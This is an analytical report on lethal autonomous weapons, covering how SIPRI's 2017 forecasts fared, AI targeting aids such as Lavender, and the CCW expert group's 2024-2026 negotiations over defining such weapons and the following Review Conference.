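Armies also use AI that does not control weapons, such as decision aids that search data and suggest targets but leave the attack to people. Of the 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting that Boulanin and Verbruggen had found by 2017, 50 only advised an operator and 49 could attack without one. The rest were unarmed or hard to classify.

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli program. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated how likely each resident of Gaza was to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the program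 was wrong in about one case in ten. If both figures are right, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Another Israeli program, the Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb.

In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI in a similar role. The head of US Central Command said that AI tools helped his staff sift through large amounts of data quickly, and that people made the final decisions about what to strike. He did not say how long those decisions took or how often people rejected a suggestion, both of which matter given the Israeli officers' account.

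None of this software is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, because a person orders each strike. Lavender is therefore not proof that LAWS exist. The ICRC's 2015 wording comes closest to covering Lavender, because it includes identifying a target as part of selecting one.

Still, a person's approval may not amount to much. Boulanin and Verbruggen summarised research on "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too much. People check a system less carefully the more reliable they think it is and the busier they are with other work. Distrust can also be deadly, because operators may ignore correct information from a system. The study's example is the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended that the GGE look beyond targeting to the use of autonomy for processing intelligence, which looks like better advice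 now than it probably did then.

### Eleven claims and what became of them

Two forecasts shaped the early debate. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that some military and robotics experts thought fully autonomous weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The letter described their deployment as feasible "within years, not decades". 3,105 researchers in AI and robotics had signed it by February 2017.

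The table sets these beside nine later claims. The verdicts take each claim in its authors' sense and as of its date.

| Source | Claim | Evidence cited | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Fully autonomous weapons possible within 20 to 30 years | Predictions by military and robotics experts | Drones able to find their own targets were in mass use within 14 years | Too slow for weapons that pick targets; open for weapons that could apply the law |
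| Open letter, 2015 | Deployment feasible "within years, not decades" | None | Possible use in Libya in 2020; mass use of AI-guided drones by 2026 | Largely right, but its own example remains unproven |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | Machine learning in weapons "remains, for now, limited to experimental research" | Technical literature and a 2016 magazine article | Large-scale use on Ukrainian drones from 2025 | True in 2017; out of date by 2025 |
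| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | "Only four operational" loitering weapons could find and attack targets alone | Their dataset and a 2015 book chapter | The UN panel named a Turkish one in Libya in 2020; the Hornet followed | True within the sample; out of date by about 2020 |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | Most target recognition works only on "large and well-defined military objects" | A 2011 review of the field | Ukrainian drones home in on vans, and ground robots detect soldiers | True in 2017; out of date by 2026 |
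| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | Armies can rarely use commercial autonomous technology unmodified | None; an argument from battlefield conditions | Ukrainian forces adapt cheap modular drones quickly | True, but modifying it proved easier than they implied |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | Slow adoption, unless modern armies go to war | A historian's interview and studies of past wars | Fast adoption after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Held, with its exception |
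| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | Barriers to developing robotic systems are "very low" | Drone prices and a 2015 think-tank report | Ukraine builds millions of FPV drones a year | Held |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | Civilian industry leads innovation in autonomy | Research budgets | A former Google chief executive founded the Hornet's maker | Held |
| Carmakers, in the 2017 study | Self-driving cars on a large scale by 2018 (Tesla) or 2020 (Toyota and Ford) | A Quora thread and two news articles | Driverless taxis opened to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 | Too early |
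| Russia, 2018 | No LAWS are in operation | Lack of "working samples" and of an agreed definition | The Harpy was already in service | False under the American and ICRC definitions; untestable under Russia's |

The Harpy already fitted Human Rights Watch's definition of a fully autonomous weapon in 2012. The estimate of 20 to 30 years therefore makes sense only for a more capable machine, perhaps one that could replace a soldier. The organisation gave the estimate as a reason to ban such weapons early, but a government that wanted to wait could use it to justify the delay.

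The open letter has held up better, partly because it claimed less. Its signatories wrote that deployment would be feasible, which a few working examples are enough to confirm. They also expected such weapons to become cheap and easy to mass-produce, and ten thousand Hornets in one summer fits that well. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. It is unclear whether a Kargu-2 did this in Libya. In Ukraine, the best evidence concerns vehicles and supply lines, and there is no public count of the people software has selected as targets.

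In November 2017 Israel described LAWS as "futuristic", which seems at odds with Boulanin and Verbruggen's study. All four of the loitering weapons the study found capable of attacking on their own came from Israel. Like Russia, Israel could defend its statement only by using a definition that excluded its own products.

The claim about commercial technology is harder to judge. Boulanin and Verbruggen reasoned that a battlefield is harsher than a street, and that an enemy will try to fool the sensors. Their example was a self-driving supply vehicle, which has to survive in enemy territory and come back, whereas an FPV drone only has to work once. They also noted that anyone could build small drones from inexpensive civilian parts. But they concluded that established defence companies were "bound to play a central role" in supplying armies with autonomy, whereas the Hornet comes from a young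 company, Perennial Autonomy, which developed the AI targeting itself.

Boulanin and Verbruggen did not endorse the carmakers' dates either. They called self-driving cars an emerging technology, pointed out that the companies disagreed, and explained at length why city traffic was so hard. Cars improved more slowly than their makers promised, but targeting software for drones improved faster than its critics expected, so a reader in 2017 who distrusted all optimistic forecasts equally would have underestimated that software.

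The claims about money, industry and war held up, but those about what software could do went out of date within about eight years.

### Where the errors came from

In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a blog post called "The state of computer vision and AI: we are really, really far away". He discussed a photograph of Barack Obama pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighed himself, and listed the things a computer would have to understand to see why it was funny. That autumn a deep-learning program won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and most researchers in the field soon switched to deep learning.

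Boulanin and Verbruggen cited this post twice in 2017. In one place they used it to support a passage, beginning "as of October 2017", which explains that computers could recognise walking or running but not the reason for it. That was probably still correct, but the evidence was five years older than the date given, so a delegate had no way to tell that the field had changed in between. By 2023 general-purpose AI models could explain jokes in photographs. The study's evidence on how badly target recognition performed in clutter and poor weather came from an even older review, published in 2011. Elsewhere Boulanin and Verbruggen described the recent progress in deep learning and told delegates that machine learning was the development to watch, but their specific statements about limits lagged behind this general advice.

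The study's sample caused a different kind of error. To keep the work manageable, Boulanin and Verbruggen concentrated on the ten largest arms-producing countries plus Sweden and China, which left out Turkey, Iran and Ukraine. The study mentioned in passing that Turkey and Iran were developing small loitering weapons but did not follow this up. Three years later a UN panel was writing about a Turkish loitering weapon, and Russia went on to attack Ukrainian cities with Iranian-designed drones.

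The gap was wider because the dataset included loitering weapons only if they could stay in the air for more than 30 minutes. This rule excluded the American Switchblade and would exclude most FPV drones. The Kargu-2 can fly for about half an hour, so it might have been excluded even if Turkey had been in the sample. The rule made sense when the important loitering weapons were large and spent hours looking for radars, but it left out the small, cheap weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen themselves expected to drive adoption in the short term.

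They also gave much weight to military caution. Michel Goya, a historian and former French colonel, told Boulanin that "every change in a military context is risk". Germany, Britain and the United States had all started and then cancelled work on loitering weapons that could attack autonomously. The reasons included cost, technical trouble and controversy over letting a machine choose targets, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. In one survey, about a third of the participating American pilots said they would rather leave the service than fly a drone from the ground.

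These were habits of armies that had time to wait. In Ukraine, a drone that loses its radio link usually misses, so armies there had to weigh the risk of trusting the software against near-certain failure without it. The study had warned of this too, recording that the US Air Force deployed the Predator drone despite its failed operational tests because commanders wanted it badly enough.

Boulanin and Verbruggen did make an exception for war, as the table shows. They wrote that only a drastic change in global security and a major conflict between modern armies could significantly speed up adoption. That is one of the best forecasts in the literature on LAWS, but it is on page 73. The executive summary, which busy delegates were most likely to read, lists the military's lack of trust as an obstacle but leaves out what would remove it.

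Forecasts that inferred deployment from the state of research were wrong in both directions. Carmakers had cars that could drive themselves on test routes, and predicted from this that the public would buy such cars. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought machine learning was unlikely to enter deployed weapons in the near future unless engineers found a way to predict what a trained system would do. This assumed that armies would not field the technology until the problem was solved. Nobody can yet fully predict how such software will behave in conditions it has not encountered, but Ukraine and Russia fielded it anyway. Drones are cheap enough to lose, and an army at war can accept a system that often fails if it fails less often than a jammed one. One of the Red Cross's speakers had made nearly the same point in 2014, about users who would tolerate accidents.

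One passage in the study shows how easily the limits of armies' equipment can be confused with the limits of research, though either could change without the other. The study states that no deployed system could analyse a situation well enough to spot suspicious behaviour on the battlefield, but supports this by describing what the most advanced computer vision could not do.

Ifri (2026), the French Institute of International Relations, combined open sources with interviews of soldiers, officials and manufacturers in Ukraine, which suits a fast-moving subject better than open sources alone. It lists the rise of autonomous warfare first among eight groups of technologies. SIPRI had no comparable war to visit in 2017. Interviews with soldiers bring their own bias, because soldiers know what works this month on their part of the front. The pilot of the 110th Brigade was surely right about the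 software he had tried, but his judgment did not necessarily apply to the next version.

### Claims that were right for their time

Boulanin and Verbruggen can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they were describing the state of technology in 2017. Nobody has shown that their descriptions were wrong when they wrote them. They hedged with "for now" and "as of October 2017", graded the reliability of their data by colour, and warned in the study that predictions about future weapons are difficult. Later changes in the technology are not a good reason to mark down their inventory.

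The reply covers the four loitering weapons and the state of machine learning, but not the study's second aim. According to its introduction, the study was also meant to give delegates a sense of "the speed and trajectory" of progress, and an inventory taken once cannot show speed. Delegates also went on using these descriptions in meetings held years later. Even if the study was accurate in 2018, a description of weapons that looked primitive was enough for Russia to argue that the subject was hypothetical.

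Accurate descriptions also seem to be going out of date faster. The statement that machine learning in weapons was experimental stayed accurate for roughly seven years. The Institute for the Study of War's finding that the AI revolution had not reached the battlefield was fair in mid-2025, but by July 2026 Axe was writing that AI drones were everywhere.

Some earlier limits remain. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* still described AI as unable to replace the operator completely. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that AI helps ground robots identify enemy soldiers from farther away, an advance on the sentry guns of 2017, which could recognise only a human shape. But identifying a soldier is easier than noticing that he is surrendering, or judging whether the civilians nearby make the attack unlawful. Boulanin and Verbruggen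 wrote that machines could not reasonably make such judgements and might never do so, and no army has publicly shown a weapon that can.

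## 2024 to 2026: the draft text, the final report and the Review Conference

The GGE spent three years drafting a description of LAWS and rules for their use, while Russian and Ukrainian drones were starting to guide themselves in the last stretch of their attacks. In September 2026 it adopted a report with the first description of LAWS to pass by consensus. The Review Conference took up the report that November.

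### The mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the group for elements of an instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the condition they attached, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be anything from a binding protocol to a political declaration. Governments that wanted a protocol could treat the elements as its first draft, and those that opposed one could treat them as material for voluntary guidelines, so both had a reason to take part.

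The group met for ten days in each of the three years. At its second session in 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a single draft, which he revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. Delegates who disliked a phrase had to suggest a better one, and in den Bosch decided what went into the next version. He later said that this moved the group from "political positioning" to legal, military and technological detail.

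The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, in its version of 18 December 2025, opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This protected governments from having to accept one part of a deal without the rest, but it also allowed any of them to reopen a paragraph on the last day.

In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members.

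UNODA lists work by research institutes alongside the sessions, including the preview of a UNIDIR manual on applying IHL to LAWS and a March 2026 SIPRI briefing on procurement, the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will interact.

The last session began on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of speech-recognition transcripts, records in den Bosch telling delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. The transcripts contain errors, such as "little force" for "lethal force", but show which delegations objected to which words.

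### "Identify, select, and engage"

The December 2025 text characterizes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a "human operator". Under clauses A and B, a weapon still counts as a LAWS if a person has set the parameters of its targets or if someone can use it without killing anyone. Clause C allows states to change the description later or to exclude certain types of system. This characterization became paragraph 25 in the 2026 drafts.

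A weapon must identify, select and engage targets to meet the definition. The American directive mentions only selecting and engaging, so "identify" adds a condition. In practice the word probably excludes little, because a weapon cannot pick a target without recognising it somehow, if only by its signal, though a manufacturer might argue that a missile that homes in on any radar signal never identifies anything. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an analysis from a law centre at the US military academy, calls the capacity to select a target the "definitional core". The "and" makes more difference than "identify", because with "or", software that only identifies targets and leaves the attack to people could have qualified.

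Russia had argued in 2018 against any definition based on such functions, because it would cover weapons that armies already had. On 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate asked to keep all three, as long as the text described what a system can do.

China proposed that the text cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". This would have excluded equipment for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, which might kill someone by accident. India also preferred "designed to". In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons in ways their designers did not intend. The German 88-millimetre gun, for example, had been built to shoot down aircraft but proved very effective against tanks. China's wording could also have excluded the Harpy, which Israel designed to destroy radars, and most drones that hunt vehicles.

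The group kept the capability test. The United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before adoption, records in den Bosch's statement that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that the group had not adopted proposals about a system's purpose or primary function.

The term for the person also changed, from "human operator" in the December draft to "a human operating the system" in the June 2026 text, which Sari (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, quotes. Someone operating a weapon is at the controls, or at least in a position to use them, unlike a commander who approved the mission the day before. For the choice of targets, paragraph 25 uses a wider phrase that includes the people who plan an attack or decide on it, so a commander's decision does count there.

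### "Functionally integrated" and "lethal"

The parts of an autonomous weapon can be physically separate, as when a drone carries the warhead and a computer elsewhere picks the target. Mexico considered the term "functionally integrated" crucial because it made this clear. The United Kingdom objected that the term had no agreed meaning, and the United States offered a longer substitute. In den Bosch replaced "functionally integrated" with weapons and components "that operate together", which he said meant the same thing and would be easier to translate. Russia and the United Kingdom accepted this wording.

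Australia asked where such a system ends. If an analyst's software sends target data to an autonomous weapon, the two arguably operate together. Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to a LAWS, and was open to saying so more clearly.

The dispute over "lethal" was harder to settle. The word is in the group's mandate, and South Korea wanted the description to say that the system engages its target "with lethal force". IHL does not define the term and protects civilians from injury as well as death, so Panama asked what the phrase meant and whether the description would exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb. Austria, Cuba, Ireland and Nigeria also thought the phrase conflicted with clause B. Russia preferred "lethal consequences".

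In den Bosch told Panama that he needed the reference to lethal force to get consensus. He borrowed a definition of lethal force from criminal law, force that a reasonable person would expect to cause death or serious injury, and argued that clause B protected those who feared a narrower reading. Under this compromise, a system must be capable of lethal force to count as a LAWS, but it still counts as one when its user only damages a truck. The reference seems to have survived, since he said on the last afternoon that "is capable of" also applies to "the manner of engagement".

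These changes describe weapons and components that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with lethal force without intervention by a human operator.

### Who chooses the target

Clause A matters most for deciding which weapons the description covers. People always set some limits on an autonomous weapon. The Harpy's crew, for example, chooses the area, the time and the type of radar. If setting those limits counted as human intervention, no weapon would be autonomous, so the December text states that setting them does not count.

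The 2026 drafts added an exclusion to the characterization for cases where the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Ireland called this a loophole, arguing that the longer a system operates after launch, the less the operator's original judgement about the target is worth. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. In den Bosch responded by adding "and the moment of engagement", so that the exclusion would not cover a weapon that lies dormant for weeks after someone has set its targets.

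Singapore answered that nobody can fix the exact moment at which a missile or torpedo will meet a moving ship. The United Kingdom said the same was true of mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided weapons, and suggested the phrase "circumstances of engagement". Both worried that the new wording would classify familiar weapons as LAWS.

Negotiators argued separately over the order of two words. The chair proposed "specific group of targets". Bangladesh, the Red Cross and others preferred "group of specific targets", because the chair's wording might let a machine choose its own targets within a broad group that a person had named. In den Bosch objected that if someone has chosen every target individually, the word "group" adds nothing. His compromise, in a note for the record on 4 September, was that the group must be one that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular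 formation. A category within which the system decides what to attack, such as "enemy tanks", does not qualify for the exclusion.

Just Security had asked that July whether a swarm sent against a tank formation could hunt the tanks one by one. By the chair's reading, the swarm is outside the description if a commander has identified the formation, even though software assigns individual tanks to the drones. His note does not settle whether this still applies if the tanks scatter and the drones find other tanks.

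This means the characterization depends less on capability alone than he suggested. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) describes a missile that can recognise tanks. Under the American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at a tank he has identified, and autonomous if he fires it to circle an area and find a tank. Paragraph 25 treats the missile much as the Pentagon does, so the same weapon can fall inside the category in one attack and outside it in the next.

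### The American directive

The resemblance is close because the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also covers specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States recalled its view that the group did not need a working definition, since IHL applies to every weapon. But it had come to think that disagreement about which weapons the group was discussing was producing "divergent perspectives about future outcomes". Two years later it accepted a description that fits its own categories fairly well.

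Those categories may change. A July 2026 article in Just Security argued against overhauling the Pentagon's definitions, which suggests that an overhaul was under consideration. Sari, writing in 2026, still cites Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023) reproduces that directive's scope in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The scope runs from design and development to use in combat and includes guided munitions capable of automated target selection. A new Pentagon definition would not alter paragraph 25, but it could end the match between the two texts that made the paragraph easy for the United States to accept.

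### AI that recommends targets

The characterization covers the Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode. Czechia was worried about the Phalanx being covered and asked the group to leave out air defences and other systems that must react to an incoming threat within seconds. Clause C leaves room to exclude them later. The characterization does not cover a piloted drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has chosen. Whether it covers the Hornet depends on whether a person or the software picks the vehicle.

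The text does not cover software that recommends targets to people, and it usually does not cover the weapon that acts on the recommendation. A program like Lavender fires nothing, and a person orders the strike. Once that person has approved a name or a building, a human has determined the specific target, so the exclusion also applies to the missile. Paragraph 25 does not specify how long the person must look or what they must know, so the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name would have met its terms.

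There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. The mandate covers weapon systems, and a description broad enough to include every program that helps choose targets would also cover much of modern military planning. France pointed out that a system left out of the characterization is still subject to IHL. But the human role that the rules are supposed to protect is weakest in the cases this leaves out. The December text calls for measures against automation bias, but only in the use of LAWS. On 1 September the Turkish peace group PEACEMOMO and Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation held a side event at the session that dealt partly with military AI beyond weapons, which the delegates' own drafts did not cover.

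### "The test of time"

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory committee on 8 September. He said the characterization "seeks to withstand the test of time", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Its wording supports his view. Paragraph 25 does not mention AI, machine learning, sensors or levels of autonomy. It defines the category by what a system can do without a person, so better software may bring more weapons into the category but will not make it obsolete. Bulgaria praised the paragraph as "technology agnostic". China's five characteristics and the old British definition had failed on this point, because each described a machine that nobody was building. Clause C also lets states revise the description without first admitting that it was wrong.

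The same generality leaves the engineering questions unanswered. A crude drone that attacks anything shaped like a truck belongs to the same category as one that rarely makes a mistake. Only the rules in the rest of the report can distinguish them, and states made their deepest cuts there.

### What the final report left out

The chair made some of those cuts. On 3 September he circulated a revised draft without a paragraph that told states not to make, acquire or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. According to the UN transcript, he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk of such weapons being passed on to others.

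Switzerland said that day that the draft was a "minimum substantive basis" and that further deletions would endanger the whole package, but more followed. On the Friday evening Robert in den Bosch, the chair, stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group finished in the early hours of 5 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister had announced an agreement of 128 states, which was not yet public.

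The table compares the December 2025 text with the outcome, as the chair, member states and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Subject | December 2025 text | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applies | International law, "in particular IHL" | Only the law of armed conflict |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | No references to design and development |
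| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | Paragraph removed |
| Weapons that change their own mission | No significant change without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" | Absent, according to France |
| Modified weapons | Legal review if the change significantly affects targeting or effects | No agreement on when and how to review |

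The clause about weapons that change their own mission was the only part of the December text to name a type of software. It was meant to stop a weapon from learning to act outside its instructions, a danger the Red Cross had raised in 2019. Türkiye was still registering a reservation about mission parameters on the last afternoon, so the group probably dropped the clause that night.

Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These words are not in the December text, so they came from another draft. Armenia welcomed the reliability safeguards in the 3 September draft, which means at least that term remained until the final two days.

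The four words describe properties that engineers work with. UNIDIR's 2020 study of black-box weapons had already distinguished predicting what a system will do from explaining why it does it. Reliability is how consistently the system works as intended, and traceability is whether investigators can reconstruct what happened afterwards. In den Bosch said that some delegations objected to one paragraph, very likely the one containing these words, because they did not regard its terms as agreed in IHL or as having a shared meaning. The objection is legally fair, since no rule of IHL requires a weapon to be explainable. But IHL does require attackers to limit the effects of the weapons they use, and it is difficult to see how a commander could do so with a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

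In his account, the remaining requirement is that people can understand the use and expected effects of a LAWS in different circumstances. Testers can measure how often a weapon fails, but nobody has proposed a way to measure whether its effects "can be understood", and states will be able to interpret the phrase much as they like.

The wording on the human role also changed. The December text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the September transcripts, the chair, the United States and Türkiye all speak of "control and human judgment", where "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Italy added that people exercise it "directly or indirectly".

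### The American, Russian, Austrian and Red Cross positions

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not say which state wanted which cut. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria gave a similar account. It told the preparatory committee on 8 September that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the result was well below its expectations.

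The United States called the report a collective success and singled out the characterization and the paragraphs on human judgement. It described the gaps as matters on which the group "simply needs more time", such as how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. It wanted a multi-year mandate with more meetings, subgroups on particular legal or technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Its account of the deletions is more cooperative than Austria's, but both are compatible with a few governments having refused the wording.

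Russia welcomed the report but said its position was unchanged. It argued that IHL already applied in full and that LAWS could reduce the harm done in war, and it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Russia had said almost the same in 2018. It wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

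Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. It argued that more discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week, and that without a treaty each country would apply its own interpretation of the law. It wanted a negotiation based on the agreed elements.

In August, the Red Cross had joined the UN Secretary-General in renewing a call for binding rules. After the Review Conference, Jurist, a legal news service, quoted the Red Cross as regretting that states had failed to agree to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Red Cross still used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the drafters had replaced long before.

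Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the report refers only to obligations each state already has. It also denied that the text could serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Austria and Türkiye had accepted the same paragraphs for opposing purposes, which the phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed.

### The Review Conference

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. In October a cross-regional group of seven proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027.

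On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed a slower timetable. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer's draft mandate would start negotiations and produce a draft protocol by 2028. It would provide 15 days of meetings in each of the two years, and the total of 30 days would equal the time taken by the rolling text. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and called a mandate without a specified outcome a "waste of resources".

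On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, which probably won it more votes. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

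The conference opened on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and ran past its last scheduled day into Saturday 21 November. In those final hours the wording changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which Løvold attributed to Russia's objection. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weaker outcome to Russian opposition, while Jurist named both Russia and the United States. The American delegation favoured voluntary norms, and Russia also raised procedural objections.

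The GGE now has a mandate to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but states will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This postponement is perhaps more important than the change of verb to "elaborate". The UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime also had a mandate to "elaborate" it, but that mandate specified a convention from the start. The GGE's mandate leaves the legal form open, so states that want a treaty and states that want guidelines will again draft one text with different uses in mind.

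Switzerland called the result a "significant step forward". This description has some merit, because the group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument and its new one is to write the whole instrument. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reported humanitarian groups' warning that military AI is advancing far faster than the diplomacy. Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

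By the end of 2028 the GGE is due to recommend which legal form the instrument should take. That recommendation will also need consensus.

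## Did the studies change positions, or did states use them?

The elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026 have a lot in common with the advice that research institutes had been giving it since 2014. The elements describe weapons by what they can do without a person, and they centre on human control. Delegates may have learned this approach from the studies. But researchers and delegates may also have reached the same fairly obvious conclusions by looking at the same weapons, and some governments may have quoted the studies only when it suited them.

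### The eight recommendations

Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 recommendations are specific enough to compare with what the GGE on LAWS wrote later. The table lists them beside the group's reports and its December 2025 rolling text. "Taken up" means only that the main point appears in a later document, whoever put it there.

| SIPRI's advice, 2017 | Later documents and meetings | Score |
|---|---|---|
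| Discuss autonomy by function, not LAWS as a category | The name stayed, but the 2025 text covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" | Partly taken up |
| Turn from "full" autonomy to human control | 2025 text: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | Taken up |
| Look beyond targeting to swarms and intelligence processing | The 2025 text mentions neither | Ignored |
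| Explain machine learning and its limits | 2025 text: no major change to a mission "through real-time machine learning"; absent from the final report | Partly taken up, then dropped |
| Use case studies | Two weapons presented in 2018; UNIDIR's scenario workshops alongside the 2026 session | Partly taken up |
| Learn from civilian industry | Technology speakers in 2017 and 2018; the 2022 mandate asks for "technological" expertise but does not mention industry | Partly taken up |
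| Protect civilian innovation | Conclusions of 2017; tenth guiding principle of 2019 | Taken up |
| Keep civilian technology from becoming weapons for armed groups | Sixth guiding principle mentions terrorists; no clause in the 2025 text | Partly taken up, then dropped |

Both of the recommendations that score fully were popular before SIPRI made them. Human control had been the main common ground since 2014. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists the protection of civilian research among the conclusions of the 2017 session. SIPRI launched its study that same week, so it can hardly have led to that conclusion.

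Governments with technology industries had their own reasons to want that protection. On 4 September 2026 Türkiye said that nothing in the final report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, according to the United Nations transcript. Boulanin and Verbruggen had also suggested that any controls apply late in development, where civilian and military products diverge. States kept the part of their advice that reassured industry, but the final report does not mention development.

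Advice that only SIPRI gave had less effect. The group kept the term LAWS and did not examine intelligence processing, which would have led it to programs like Lavender. The functional approach did reach the rolling text, but under the Red Cross's 2014 term, "critical functions." Reaching Critical Will lists a 2025 background paper by the chair with that term in its title.

The clause on real-time learning is the part of the draft most likely to contain a technical idea from the study. Boulanin and Verbruggen had asked the group to clarify the difference between "offline" learning, which ends before an army uses the weapon, and "online" learning, which continues during use. The December 2025 clause depends on that difference. However, China had listed learning during use among its five characteristics in 2018, and the Red Cross warned against it in 2019, so delegates could have found the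 idea in at least three places.

### How three limits reached the rolling text

The idea that people set a weapon's limits before launch lasted longer. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that people decide in advance how long a loitering weapon may search, where it may search and what category of target it may attack. Some guided missiles worked similarly. Before launching Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone at an area instead of a particular vehicle, the operator had to consider whether civilians or friendly forces were there and program the missile accordingly. The Norwegian company Kongsberg described similar settings for its Naval Strike Missile, including the zones where it may fly and attack, and said operators could change them to suit different rules of engagement.

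These were descriptions of how armies used their weapons. But Boulanin and Verbruggen also proposed an exercise in which delegates would vary the loitering time, the complexity of the area and the operator's role, and work out when using such a weapon became illegal or unacceptable.

The 2020 report by SIPRI and the Red Cross, which Boulanin co-wrote, turned these settings into recommended limits on use. In 2021 the Red Cross asked states to make such limits binding, and in May 2023 the GGE included the limits in its report. The Red Cross welcomed them as "important limitations". Article 36 pointed out in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* that they applied only "where necessary". Stop Killer Robots argued in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* that this discretion made the GGE's text on limits weaker than existing law.

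Article 36 also records that on the last day of that session, the meeting sent observers and international organisations out of the room at Russia's insistence. The Red Cross was therefore probably absent when governments settled the final wording, which still included the limits.

The December 2025 text says states should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", and it omits "where necessary". None of the published complaints about the September 2026 deletions mentions these limits, so they were probably not deleted.

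There is evidence against the view that the studies caused the outcome, although the order of events fits it. The Pentagon's 2012 directive already required an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within a time that matched its commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The 2023 version added a geographical area, so the Pentagon and the institutes may have borrowed from each other. Other groups were also working on the idea. Frank Sauer's notes in *Stepping back from the brink* cite the 2020 report together with iPRAW's and three papers that Article 36 published in 2019.

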